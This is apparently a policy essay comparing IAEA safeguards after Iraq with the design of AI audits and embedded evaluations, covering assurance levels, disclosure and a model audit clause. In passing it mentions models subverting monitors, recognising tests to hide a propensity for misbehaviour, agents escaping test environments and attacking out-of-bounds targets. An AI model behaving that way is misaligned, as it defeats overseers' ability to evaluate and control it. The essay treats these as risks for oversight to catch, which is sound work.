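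Inspectors can take their own measurements, test the plant's instruments and use seals and surveillance equipment. But on routine inspections they may enter only agreed "strategic points", which a separate arrangement lists for each facility. The template also caps inspection time, which for a reactor is one-sixth of an inspector's working year. The agency may ask for only the minimum information it needs, and it must usually announce its visits at least a day or a week ahead, depending on the material.

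The agency can use special inspections to go beyond these limits. If it considers a state's information inadequate, it can seek access to other places, but it must consult the state and obtain its agreement. If they disagree, the matter can go to the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. The Board can call on the state to act without delay if it decides that the action is "essential and urgent".

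A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a government declares 100 kg of uranium in a store and the store holds exactly 100 kg, the declaration is correct. If the government also keeps 20 kg in a warehouse it never mentioned, the declaration is incomplete. Accounting can reveal a loss from the store but not the uranium in the warehouse, because that uranium was never recorded in the accounts.

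### How Iraq's programme escaped inspection

Before 1991 the agency's knowledge of Iraq came only from its twice-yearly inspections of facilities at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, according to Thome (1992), a former safeguards official who joined the team that inspected Iraq after the war. During that time Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Some of this work took place far from Tuwaitha, at sites that included Al Furat, where Iraq intended to produce centrifuges, and Al Jesira, a plant for making feed material for enrichment, according to a United Nations chronology. Other work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself.

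The declared material was also at risk. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq planned to divert its highly enriched uranium after a routine agency inspection in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. With inspections about six months apart, the next one could have come too late. More frequent inspections might have prevented this diversion, but they wouldn't have uncovered Al Furat.

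After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers in Iraq, but Iraq still tried to satisfy the inspectors with a partial list. According to FAS, an American scientists' organisation, Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 covered only material it had already declared to the agency and left out much larger amounts it had secretly acquired or produced. Checking only the items on that list would have missed this material, as well as the enrichment equipment that inspectors later traced to military camps, where the Iraqis repeatedly refused to let them in. At one camp, inspectors photographed a convoy trying to leave by the back entrance, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

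### The agreement or the agency's habits?

One explanation for the failure is that the agreement limited where inspectors could go. The rules on routine access support this explanation, since an inspector at Tuwaitha had no right to enter an undeclared building on her way to a strategic point. Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that older agreements, which cover only specified items, include a right of access to all relevant people, places and information. The comprehensive agreements extended safeguards to all of a country's peaceful nuclear material but gave inspectors narrower access on routine visits. The IAEA has argued that Iraq could not have developed most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had then had the powers they gained in 1997.

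The other explanation is that the agency did less than the agreement allowed. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, defends this view in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. She writes that in the first two decades inspectors focused on declared material "as a practical rather than legal matter". They looked for undeclared production inside declared facilities, particularly research reactors, but not elsewhere in the country.

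Rockwood's best evidence comes from the negotiations of 1970 and 1971, when South Africa proposed limiting inspection to material that the state had reported and the other negotiators rejected the proposal. A consultancy had documented the episode by 1984, so the agency didn't invent the broad reading after Iraq embarrassed it. But Rockwood has a professional interest in a broad reading of agreements that she helped to interpret. Lawyers also treat the parties' later conduct as evidence of what a treaty means, and for twenty years that conduct pointed to a narrower mandate.

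The safeguards agreement covered all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but gave inspectors limited means of finding material the government hid.

The inspectors could have asked for a special inspection, but only if they had reason to think Iraq's information inadequate. Routine visits to Tuwaitha gave them little reason for doubt. The IAEA could have looked for one in published sources, which it says were quite numerous by the late 1980s. Reading them required no new right of access, so habit seems a better explanation than limited access for why the agency hadn't gathered information that might have justified using its strongest power.

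The agency's checklists may have reinforced this habit. In the late 1980s it introduced the Safeguards Criteria, which specified how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility. The agency set deadlines for detecting a diversion by working out how a state might divert material from a facility and how long it would then take to make the material usable in a weapon. The deadlines ranged from a month for unirradiated material that could go straight into a weapon to a year for material that needed further processing. The agency also set target probabilities of detection of 20, 50 or 90 per cent.

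However, the Criteria listed only the inspectors' tasks, not their objectives. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) acknowledges that inspectors therefore focused more on completing the tasks than on achieving the objectives. This is unusually direct evidence, from the inspecting organisation itself, that a list narrowed its work. The list can't fully explain what happened in Iraq, because the agency was concentrating on declared material long before it wrote the Criteria.

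### The changes after Iraq

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said in *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) that the main aim of the reforms was to make the agency better able to detect, and gain access to, nuclear activities that states should have declared. Some of the reforms needed new legal authority. Others gave inspectors more information or more freedom to decide how to use the authority they already had.

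| Change | Legal authority | Information | Inspectors' discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board decisions, 1991–93 | Confirmed | Earlier plans of facilities, more reports on trade | Little change |
| North Korea, 1993 | Existing power used | Board demanded access to more sites and records | Little change |
| Environmental sampling, from 1995 | No change at places already open to inspectors | Traces of undeclared work | Slightly wider |
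| Model Additional Protocol, 1997 | Extended, in states that accept it | Much wider declarations and access | Wider |
| State-level approach, from 2001 | No change, according to the agency | Fuller use of existing information | Much wider |

The Board began with South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons and joined the treaty. In September 1991 it asked Blix to verify that the country's inventory was correct and complete. In February 1992 it affirmed that every comprehensive agreement already required the agency to check for undeclared material, so no state had to sign anything new.

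The Board also reinterpreted the template's clause on plans for new facilities, which requires a state to supply them "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. The Board decided this meant as soon as the state had decided to build. States then had to keep sending information as the designs developed, as Rockwood describes. Inspectors could therefore learn about a plant well before it operated, although the clause's wording had not changed. According to the IAEA, the Board also endorsed a scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and certain equipment.

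A case in North Korea soon tested the confirmed power. In February 1993 Blix told the Board that the agency had found an anomaly in North Korea's initial declaration, which suggested that the country might have undeclared plutonium. The Board backed the inspectors' questions about whether the declaration was complete. It decided that access to additional information and locations was "essential and urgent", the wording in the template that allows the Board to demand action without delay.

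Four years later, the IAEA Bulletin (1997) still reported "continuing difficulty in verifying" North Korea's initial report. The inspectors' legal power to ask a question did not enable them to compel a government to cooperate. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1994) had listed strong support from the Security Council among the things the agency needed to deal with suspect cases, along with more information and access to any relevant location.

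At the end of 1993 the agency began a two-year review called Programme 93+2. Its staff sorted the proposed reforms into those that existing agreements permitted and those that needed new authority. In 1995 the Board took note of the agency's plan to start on the first group.

Environmental sampling was in that group. Inspectors wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, which looks for traces of nuclear material. The agency codes the samples so that the analysts don't know which country they come from. Dust on a wall can show that someone processed plutonium there even if the operator never recorded it. Inspectors could therefore learn about undeclared work without entering any new buildings.

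The template probably made this easier. It allows inspectors to use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible" and requires the agency to take full account of new technology. If it had allowed only a fixed list of instruments, states might have had to amend their agreements one by one.

The second group of reforms became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must provide information about its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and about related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples beyond declared locations. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the undeclared buildings without first justifying a special inspection.

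The Protocol gives inspectors better means of examination without widening the scope of the underlying agreement, which already covered undeclared material. It is optional, and by 2014 some states had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol. Rockwood gave Iran as an example.

A third kind of arrangement left inspectors even less to examine. From 1974 the agency let states with little or no nuclear material suspend most of the detailed provisions of their agreements, including the requirement to submit an initial report for verification. In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness and tightened the terms, but 42 states still used the original version in July 2014.

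### From facilities to whole countries

The last major change gave inspectors more discretion. Under the state-level approach, the agency considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole, works out the routes by which the country could obtain material for a weapon (staff call this an acquisition path analysis), and plans inspections around them.

The IAEA gives the example of a country that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The government could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret site, irradiate them in the reactor and extract the plutonium at another secret site. The agency would set an objective for detecting each step. Accounting at the plant might reveal the diversion, inspections at the reactor might reveal its misuse, and open sources or satellite images might point to the secret sites. A team that inspected each facility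 separately could easily miss the connection between them.

The agency first applied a plan of this kind in Australia in 2001, and by 2014 it had plans for 53 countries. All 53 countries had accepted the Protocol, and the agency had concluded that their declarations were correct and complete. The old Criteria, with adjustments, remained the main basis for deciding what inspectors did at declared facilities in these countries.

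As the agency widened its search for hidden programmes, it also used its discretion to check some declared ones less. If it was satisfied that a country had no secret plant for extracting plutonium, it could visit an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times. The savings mattered because the agency's budget wasn't keeping up with its work. In the five years before the 2014 document, the quantity of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 14 per cent and the agency took on 136 more facilities and other locations.

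### The dispute over discretion

Nobody seriously challenged the state-level approach until 2012, when Russia objected. Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement itself. Other countries shared some of its concerns. They feared that the agency's staff would make political judgments about them and questioned whether the staff could make such a change without the Board's approval.

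Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, warned that safeguards should not become a tool for pressuring certain countries or rewarding others for "political loyalty". According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2014), governments were also unsure which states the new approach would cover and whether the agency could vet all the data it would need. Russia in particular questioned the use of third-party information. A rival's intelligence service might supply misleading evidence, and a government might have to answer accusations whose source it couldn't examine.

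Pollution inspections in Gujarat were more effective when regulators could choose which plants to inspect. But countries have to agree to nuclear inspections, and some regard being singled out as an insult or a threat.

The agency replied that it would consider only six factors about each country:

- the type of agreement and the agency's past conclusions
- the country's nuclear fuel cycle and technical capabilities
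- the capabilities of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether the agency can use particular methods there
- the country's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience of inspecting it

The agency promised to use the same procedures for all countries with the same type of agreement and to consult each country about its plan. It also said path analysis considers what is technically possible and doesn't involve judging a government's intentions. Most information would continue to come from states and the agency's own inspections, and staff would check anything from third parties. The approach would create no new rights or obligations, though it could change how often and how intensively inspectors used their existing powers.

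These constraints limit the agency's judgment but don't remove it. Suppose two countries have identical reactors and one answers the agency's questions slowly. The agency might inspect that country more often and say that its weaker cooperation is an objective reason. The country might call the extra inspections a punishment for its poor relationship with the agency. A common procedure can make such decisions easier to review, but it can't guarantee that both sides will consider them fair.

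Some critics went further and disputed the agency's authority to check for completeness at all. They accepted that it could follow up signs of undeclared activity, but said it had no right to look for them. Rockwood answers that people who don't look for something are unlikely to find it, and recalls Blix's story of a man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to see there. She warns that if the critics' reading prevailed, a state without the Protocol could block the investigation of suspected secret work, and inspectors might have to return to their pre-1991 methods.

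Critics also pointed out that nobody can prove the absence of undeclared material. The agency agrees, but in Iraq in 2003 it looked for signs that the weapons programme had resumed, found none, and could conclude with high confidence that it hadn't. That conclusion was right, but the inspectors had Security Council powers beyond those in an ordinary agreement, so their success doesn't show how well a routine search would work.

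The Board took note of the agency's 2014 explanation, as a delegate told the United Nations that year. The agency uses "taking note" as a neutral term that doesn't amount to approval.

### What carries over to AI

The distinction between correctness and completeness also applies to AI audits. A developer might give an auditor accurate test results for ten models and fail to mention an eleventh that only its own staff use. An auditor who verified those results would have established that the developer's account was correct, but not that it was complete. The eleventh model may be the dangerous one, as an unreleased model was behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

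Iraq's case also suggests that inspectors can leave a broad power unused if they know only what the inspected party tells them. The EU's AI Office could face this problem with its Article 92 power to investigate models.

Other parts of the nuclear system would be hard to apply to AI. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring what a plant has left, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material a weapon requires and which industrial steps lead to one. AI evaluators have no agreed level of capability that makes a model dangerous, and the routes to harm are less well understood.

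States are also bound more tightly than AI developers. A state can't change its safeguards agreement without the agency's consent, and the agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas a developer in Illinois can rewrite its safety framework and publish the reasons afterwards. But the Additional Protocol needed each state's consent, while a legislature can pass one law that widens an audit for every company under its jurisdiction.

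A state can't hire a more lenient inspectorate. It may object to an individual inspector, but the agency then proposes another, and repeated refusals can go to the Board. Member states and the agency each pay their own costs, and the agency pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request. A state that isn't a member has to reimburse the agency, but still can't choose a different inspectorate. An AI evaluator who depends on a developer's fees or invitations has much less protection. Nuclear inspectors already had this independence before 1991, yet they spent two decades looking mainly at what governments had declared.

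## Designs that keep evaluations broad, and their costs

Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme even though they had a broad mandate and Iraq couldn't replace them with a friendlier agency. An AI law could fail in a similar way if its drafters addressed only one cause of narrowing. They might, for example, require an auditor to consider every serious danger but let the developer choose and pay her.

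The table compares seven designs by the kind of narrowing each might prevent. An evaluator may ask fewer questions, put less effort into some of them, or report less than she found.

| Design | Narrowing it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety duty beside the specific terms | Fewer questions | Weak: nuclear inspectors had a broad duty and left much of it unused | Companies can't tell in advance what will count against them |
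| Reserved share of effort for open-ended work | Less effort | Theory only | Less time for the required tests |
| Right to investigate incidents | Fewer questions | One detailed case, the Hugging Face investigation | Work starts after the damage |
| Several evaluators with different remits | Fewer questions | Mixed: OpenAI's four evaluators leave gaps | Few qualified people |
| Payment and assignment by a third party | Less effort, thinner reports | Strong for honest reporting in Gujarat, none for breadth | Someone has to run and fund the scheme |
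| Publication of what was left out | Thinner reports | Reports often omit it, but no test of the remedy | Attackers learn what nobody tested |
| Periodic revision of the criteria | Fewer questions | Nuclear safeguards after 1991 | Results from different years stop being comparable |

### A general duty and a company-wide view

A law could require an auditor to run ten named tests and also to report any other serious danger. If she has to report only the dangers she happens to notice, the second requirement adds almost no expense, and an auditor who saw a model encouraging a user's delusions would have to report it. If she has to search for other dangers, somebody must pay for the search and decide when she has done enough. An auditor worried about lawsuits might also protect herself by putting the same page of general warnings in every report.

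*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more concrete way to broaden what evaluators examine. Auditors would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. The last category would include the harm to lonely users that a company could drop from its list under the EU's Code. In every category, auditors would compare the company's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice as well as the company's own policies. A developer with a weak safety framework could therefore receive a critical report even if it followed that framework perfectly.

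The proposal also makes the company, rather than a single model, the main thing to audit. It aims to prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. These can arise in four ways:

- The auditor examines the well-guarded public model, while the company runs a riskier version internally or supplies one to a partner.
- The company changes the system after the test, perhaps by connecting the model to a new tool or relaxing a filter.
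- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions.
- The company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) carelessly. A thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. The hardware matters because an unannounced training run still uses chips. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which gives it 240,000 chip-hours a day. If its records account for only 200,000 of them, the auditor can ask about the other 40,000. Because computing time is finite, chip-hour records are the closest thing AI has to the accounts that nuclear inspectors check. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that such accounting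 is technically hard and that auditors in less demanding engagements will probably have to take the company's word.

Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from wider audits. They accept that an individual audit may concentrate on one subject, as long as other audits together cover the rest. This works only if someone is responsible for finding the gaps.

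### Four levels of assurance

The same proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. The lowest corresponds to best practice in early 2026, and the highest is meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What she could still miss | Estimated cost |
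|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Key systems in more depth, safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in anything she didn't sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
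| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and relevant internal messages | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Methods of evasion unknown even to experts | Several million dollars a year |

The contributors describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that neither of the two higher levels was feasible yet, but that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

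An AAL-2 auditor can verify that a developer's account is correct but would not reliably find what it omits. The audit covers all the company's activities by default only at AAL-3. A legislature that requires AAL-2 audits should therefore not expect them to reveal a model the developer has hidden.

The levels also combine depth with breadth, though a real engagement can have one without the other. Apollo's four-month engagement at OpenAI matches AAL-2 in length and partly in access, but it covers only subversion by models. With $1.2 million, a regulator could buy between two and four AAL-1 audits of different systems or perhaps one AAL-2 audit, which is more likely to find that staff don't follow the written policy.

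Limited access can narrow an audit even when its formal scope is wide. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore also recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as a financial auditor may withhold a clean opinion when she can't get evidence. If a developer wouldn't let an AI auditor see its records of internal use, the auditor could not report that she had found no problems there. This gives companies a reason to open their records, but someone independent has to decide quickly whether a company's reason for refusing is adequate.

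### Incidents and new criteria

The Hugging Face investigation is the strongest evidence for a right to examine incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development. The argument serves Apollo's interests, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the attack support it.

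The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to assess "any significant incidents of real-world harm". A statute would need wider wording, because if an agent escaped from a test environment, looked around and did nothing, the company could argue that no harm had occurred and that no outsider had a right to investigate. Evaluators may learn as much about the company's controls from such a near miss as from an attack. But a company may log fewer near misses if the statute covers them.

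Revising the criteria to include what evaluators discover makes them check for it routinely. Nuclear inspectors gained most of their new methods, including those in the Additional Protocol, only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. For AI, revising the criteria on a fixed schedule would be safer than waiting for a disaster, since a list from 2025 may omit something that models learn to do in 2027.

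But each revision could also weaken the list, and disinformation platforms and AI developers have both used revisions to withdraw promises, so it matters who writes the revisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the government approving its standards. Annual revisions would also make it harder to tell whether models had become safer or the tests easier, unless the body kept running some old tests alongside the new ones.

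### Reserving effort for unlisted questions

A right to examine unlisted questions is of little use to an evaluator who has no time left for them. A contract could require her to spend a fixed share of her effort on such questions. The model based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory gives an idea of the tradeoff. Without this requirement, with k at 0.5 and rewards of 12 for listed effort and 6 for unlisted effort, she does 12 units of listed work and no unlisted work.

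Suppose the contract reserves a fifth of her effort, so that t2 = t1/4. What she gets from the work, minus its cost, becomes:

12·t1 + 6·(t1/4) − (t1²/2 + t1²/32 + t1²/8) = 13.5·t1 − 0.65625·t1²

This is largest when t1 = 13.5/1.3125, or about 10.3, which makes t2 about 2.6. The rule adds 2.6 units of unlisted work and reduces listed work by 1.7 units. If k is −0.5 and the reward for listed effort is 10, she already devotes 46 per cent of her effort to unlisted questions, so the rule changes nothing. A legislator who doesn't know whether listed work crowds out other work can therefore reserve a modest share with little risk.

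In the model, somebody can measure effort. In practice, an evaluator can rerun easy tests under a new name and log the day as "exploration". Asking her to publish what she tried would make this harder, but readers would still struggle to tell a careful search that found nothing from a lazy one.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Hiring several evaluators with different remits also protects some effort, because one team's deadline doesn't take up another team's time. The Forum's letter asks companies to embed several organisations across a range of priority risks and to let them say where their conclusions differ. OpenAI's four agreements follow the first part of this advice, but only for alignment and related safeguards. Different remits make an evaluation broader only if someone checks them against a list of the risks.

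The number of qualified people is the main limit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, measures under discussion in October included barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each took four evaluators on those terms, they would need 24 separate teams. The rule would protect secrets, but it would also keep evaluators from noticing when two developers have the same problem.

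The letter also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, no owner or governing body drawn from those companies, and no payment that depends on the findings. It adds that their funding should continue even if their conclusions are unwelcome. The distinction between evaluator and supplier can quickly become unclear, as Goodfire's case shows. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

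The letter doesn't forbid a company from paying its evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* is stricter at AAL-3, where someone other than the audited company must pay. The Gujarat experiment supports separate payment combined with random assignment and independent checks, at least where auditors measure agreed pollutants. But whoever pays can also narrow the work. A fund that gave grants only for biology and cybersecurity would produce evaluators of those risks, and the EU's tender may do the same. To protect breadth, a fund would have to give some of its money without specifying the risk to be examined.

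California has approached the problem through the standards and state registry for auditors in SB 813 and AB 1405, although its frontier law still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. A registry may help customers avoid incompetent firms, but a registered auditor can still accept a contract that limits the audit to one narrow question. The standards could do more if they set a minimum scope or made auditors disclose what they left out. If they prescribed a list of tests instead, California's auditors might treat the list much as New York's auditors treated the impact ratio.

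### Publishing what was left out

METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Its published summary states that it doesn't assess the model's alignment, according to Tom's Guide. Without that statement, a reader might have taken the summary as a judgment on the whole model.

Other evaluators often give readers much less information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 on how fully they described their own context. A report got 2 points for a comprehensive description of an item, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none.

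| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators examined | 1.25 |
| How they examined it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How someone chose and paid them | 0.15 |

All 20 reports gave at least a general idea of scope, but 13 gave no information about access and resources, and 17 gave none about selection and payment. Selection and payment hardly apply to the many reports in which developers described their own models, but all seven reports from METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero on that item. The scores measure disclosure, not quality. The newest report is from February 2025, before the recent contracts that let evaluators describe their limits.

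Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card" with these six items, which evaluators could add to an existing report. Evaluators would also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations. One useful entry lists the changes that would make the result out of date. An evaluator might state on the card that they had 15 days with one model, tested only cyberattacks, could not interview staff, and would not stand by the result if the company connected the model to new tools.

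Disclosing what an evaluator did not examine takes little effort and helps regulators see which questions to assign next. But it doesn't make anyone examine the missing risks, and a company can list the omissions honestly and leave them unexamined. The list may also help an attacker.

Companies can resist even this. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over the full text of reports. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only to protect a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and would limit the time they take. It would also give evaluators direct access to the company's board, so the board could see findings withheld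 from the public.

The AI Evaluator Forum has written terms of this kind into a standard called AEF-1, and says that Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. The standard is voluntary, but it binds the parties once they put it in a contract. It would be most useful if many evaluators refused to work without it, because a developer could not then get softer terms by asking another evaluator.

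### Who chooses the claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, which is meant to make an evaluation specific without confining it to a list of tests. How broad the evaluation is then depends on how the claims are worded. "Our monitor flagged no subversion in these 500 transcripts" can be true while the models misbehave everywhere else. But a single counterexample in any record would falsify "Our models have never attempted subversion during internal use", so an evaluator has reason to look through all the records.

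A developer that wrote its own claims would probably prefer the first kind. In October 2026, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) therefore started from what a developer would need to be able to say to continue safely, and arrived at four claims. Six weeks later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced Apollo's work at OpenAI, named four areas that closely matched those claims. Here the evaluator drafted the claims and the developer accepted them, which is better than a company's own list or a vague request to check safety.

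One of the four claims became weaker. Apollo's October version was that strong tests suggest the model has no *propensity* for subversion, while in the pilot Apollo examines whether tests can *elicit* subversion. The pilot's question is easier to settle, but a model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them and still have the propensity. OpenAI also kept control over what Apollo can examine. Access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

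The method works best when someone can say in advance what a safe developer must be able to claim. Apollo could derive four such claims for subversion, but it would be harder to write a similar list for harms that nobody has noticed yet.

### An evaluator without a compliance remit

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models without having to decide whether a company has complied with a law. It aims to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, explains that the institute set its own priorities, including misuse. It considered testing a model again when the model exceeded the previous state of the art, when the company changed the system significantly, or when outsiders found new ways to draw out its abilities.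 An annual auditor has no similar reason to return between audits when someone publishes a new way around a model's safeguards.

Suppose a tester asks a model to attack one simulated target, and the model also attacks others that were out of bounds. An auditor required to certify only how well the model can attack the assigned target might have nowhere to record the other attacks. The institute could report them as a separate finding.

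But the institute relies on voluntary access, so the company decides when to cooperate. The institute can't insist on seeing a model that a developer uses only internally, or on getting the training data that might explain the extra attacks. It may also hesitate to publish something that could lose it access to the next model. There is no evidence that it has held back, but METR's investigators admitted to a similar worry at OpenAI, and an outsider would rarely see the effect.

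A legal right of access would remove much of this dependence, as Article 92 does for the EU's AI Office. But legislators usually grant such rights for a specific purpose, and an official who may demand only what she needs to check compliance will tend to ask about compliance. Britain could avoid this by giving the institute a right to examine any frontier model for serious risks and leaving penalties to another body. Companies might then become more guarded with the institute's staff.

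### The case for a narrow scope

The best argument for a narrow scope is that a company that can be fined should know beforehand what the law requires. If an auditor could fail a company for a risk she thought of during the audit, two companies with the same practices might receive different penalties because one auditor thought of a risk that the other didn't. Better auditors wouldn't solve this problem, because companies still wouldn't know beforehand which risks they would be judged on.

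Narrow tests are also easier to interpret and compare. Reuel told NPR that more sources of variance affect the result as an evaluation widens from a model to a system to many interacting agents. If one company's model helps with a simulated attack in 20 per cent of runs and another's does so in 10 per cent, the difference might come from the models, the tools or how each team wrote the prompts. A fixed test rules out some of these explanations. Comparability also matters to governments. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), seeks reporting principles that would let readers compare results from different kinds of evaluators.

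Money and people are also scarce. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that several of the agents tested on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench each cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits. The Frontier Model Forum recommends bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This is sensible, but if the developer decides where results are likely to be meaningful, the assessors will tend to share its blind spots.

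Deeper access creates its own risks. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that attackers could steal or manipulate a model during a remote evaluation. They preferred on-site work but considered it unfeasible in early 2025. METR now has desks at Anthropic, so on-site work is now feasible for at least a few evaluators. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as a trade secret can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. In that case, no confidentiality clause can satisfy both sides.

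Even with perfectly comparable scores, a regulator could be wrong about what happens in use, because a precise result may not apply outside the test. Chen and colleagues point out that results at one level of scope may not carry over to another. They cite a randomised trial by METR in which software developers, contrary to expectations, took longer to finish tasks with AI tools.

Most of these arguments are about penalties and budgets, and are compatible with letting evaluators look beyond a fixed list. A law can limit penalties to breaches of published requirements and still fund a broader search. If the company also gets a chance to correct factual errors before publication, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, an unexpected finding needn't be unfair to it.

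### One audit clause, redrafted

The following invented clause resembles a typical compliance review:

> Once a year, an auditor whom the Developer selects and pays shall verify that the Developer has run the tests in Schedule A on each model it releases to the public. The Developer shall give the auditor the documents needed to verify this. The auditor shall report any missing test to the Developer.

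A broader version could keep the list and add most of the designs discussed above:

> Once a year, and after any serious incident or near miss, an independent auditor whom the Agency assigns and pays shall verify that the Developer has run the tests in Schedule A on each model that it releases or uses internally. The auditor shall spend at least one-fifth of its effort on severe risks that Schedule A does not name, including harm that builds up across many users. The Developer shall give the auditor the documents, systems and staff interviews that the auditor reasonably requests to assess severe risks. The auditor shall publish its findings and state what it did not examine and why. The Developer may redact only security-sensitive, personal or proprietary material, and the auditor shall mark each redaction. The Agency shall revise Schedule A every year. Penalties apply only to tests that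 Schedule A required when the Developer released the model or began to use it.

| Narrow wording | Redrafted wording | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Once a year" | Also "after any serious incident or near miss" | The auditor can start from an event that no test anticipated | Unplanned work; companies may log fewer near misses |
| "whom the Developer selects and pays" | "whom the Agency assigns and pays" | She can't lose the client by reporting bad news | The Agency needs money and the skill to choose well |
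| "releases to the public" | "releases or uses internally" | The audit covers models that customers never see | More models to check, with more secrets at risk |
| No unlisted work | "at least one-fifth of its effort" | Schedule A can't take up all her time | Fewer hours for the listed tests |
| No other risks | "harm that builds up across many users" | A risk need not come from a single catastrophe | It is harder to agree on what is severe |
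| "documents necessary for that purpose" | "documents, systems and staff interviews" for assessing severe risks | Her access no longer depends on the list | Disputes over what is reasonable |
| "report any missing test to the Developer" | "publish its findings and state what it did not examine" | Readers can distinguish a clean result from an unasked question | Attackers can read it too |
| No revision | "revise Schedule A every year" | New dangers can become required tests | Lobbying, and weaker comparisons over time |
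| No mention of penalties | "only to tests that Schedule A required" | The company knows what it can be fined for | It can ignore other findings for a while |

Suppose the auditor discovers that a new model reinforces some users' delusions, and Schedule A contains no test for this. Under the first clause, she would confirm that the developer had run the required tests and would not have to mention the problem. Under the second, she could investigate it in her reserved time, ask for the developer's records of similar complaints and publish what she found. The developer would pay no fine. If the Agency then added a test for the problem to Schedule A, the developer would have to run it on its next model or face a penalty.
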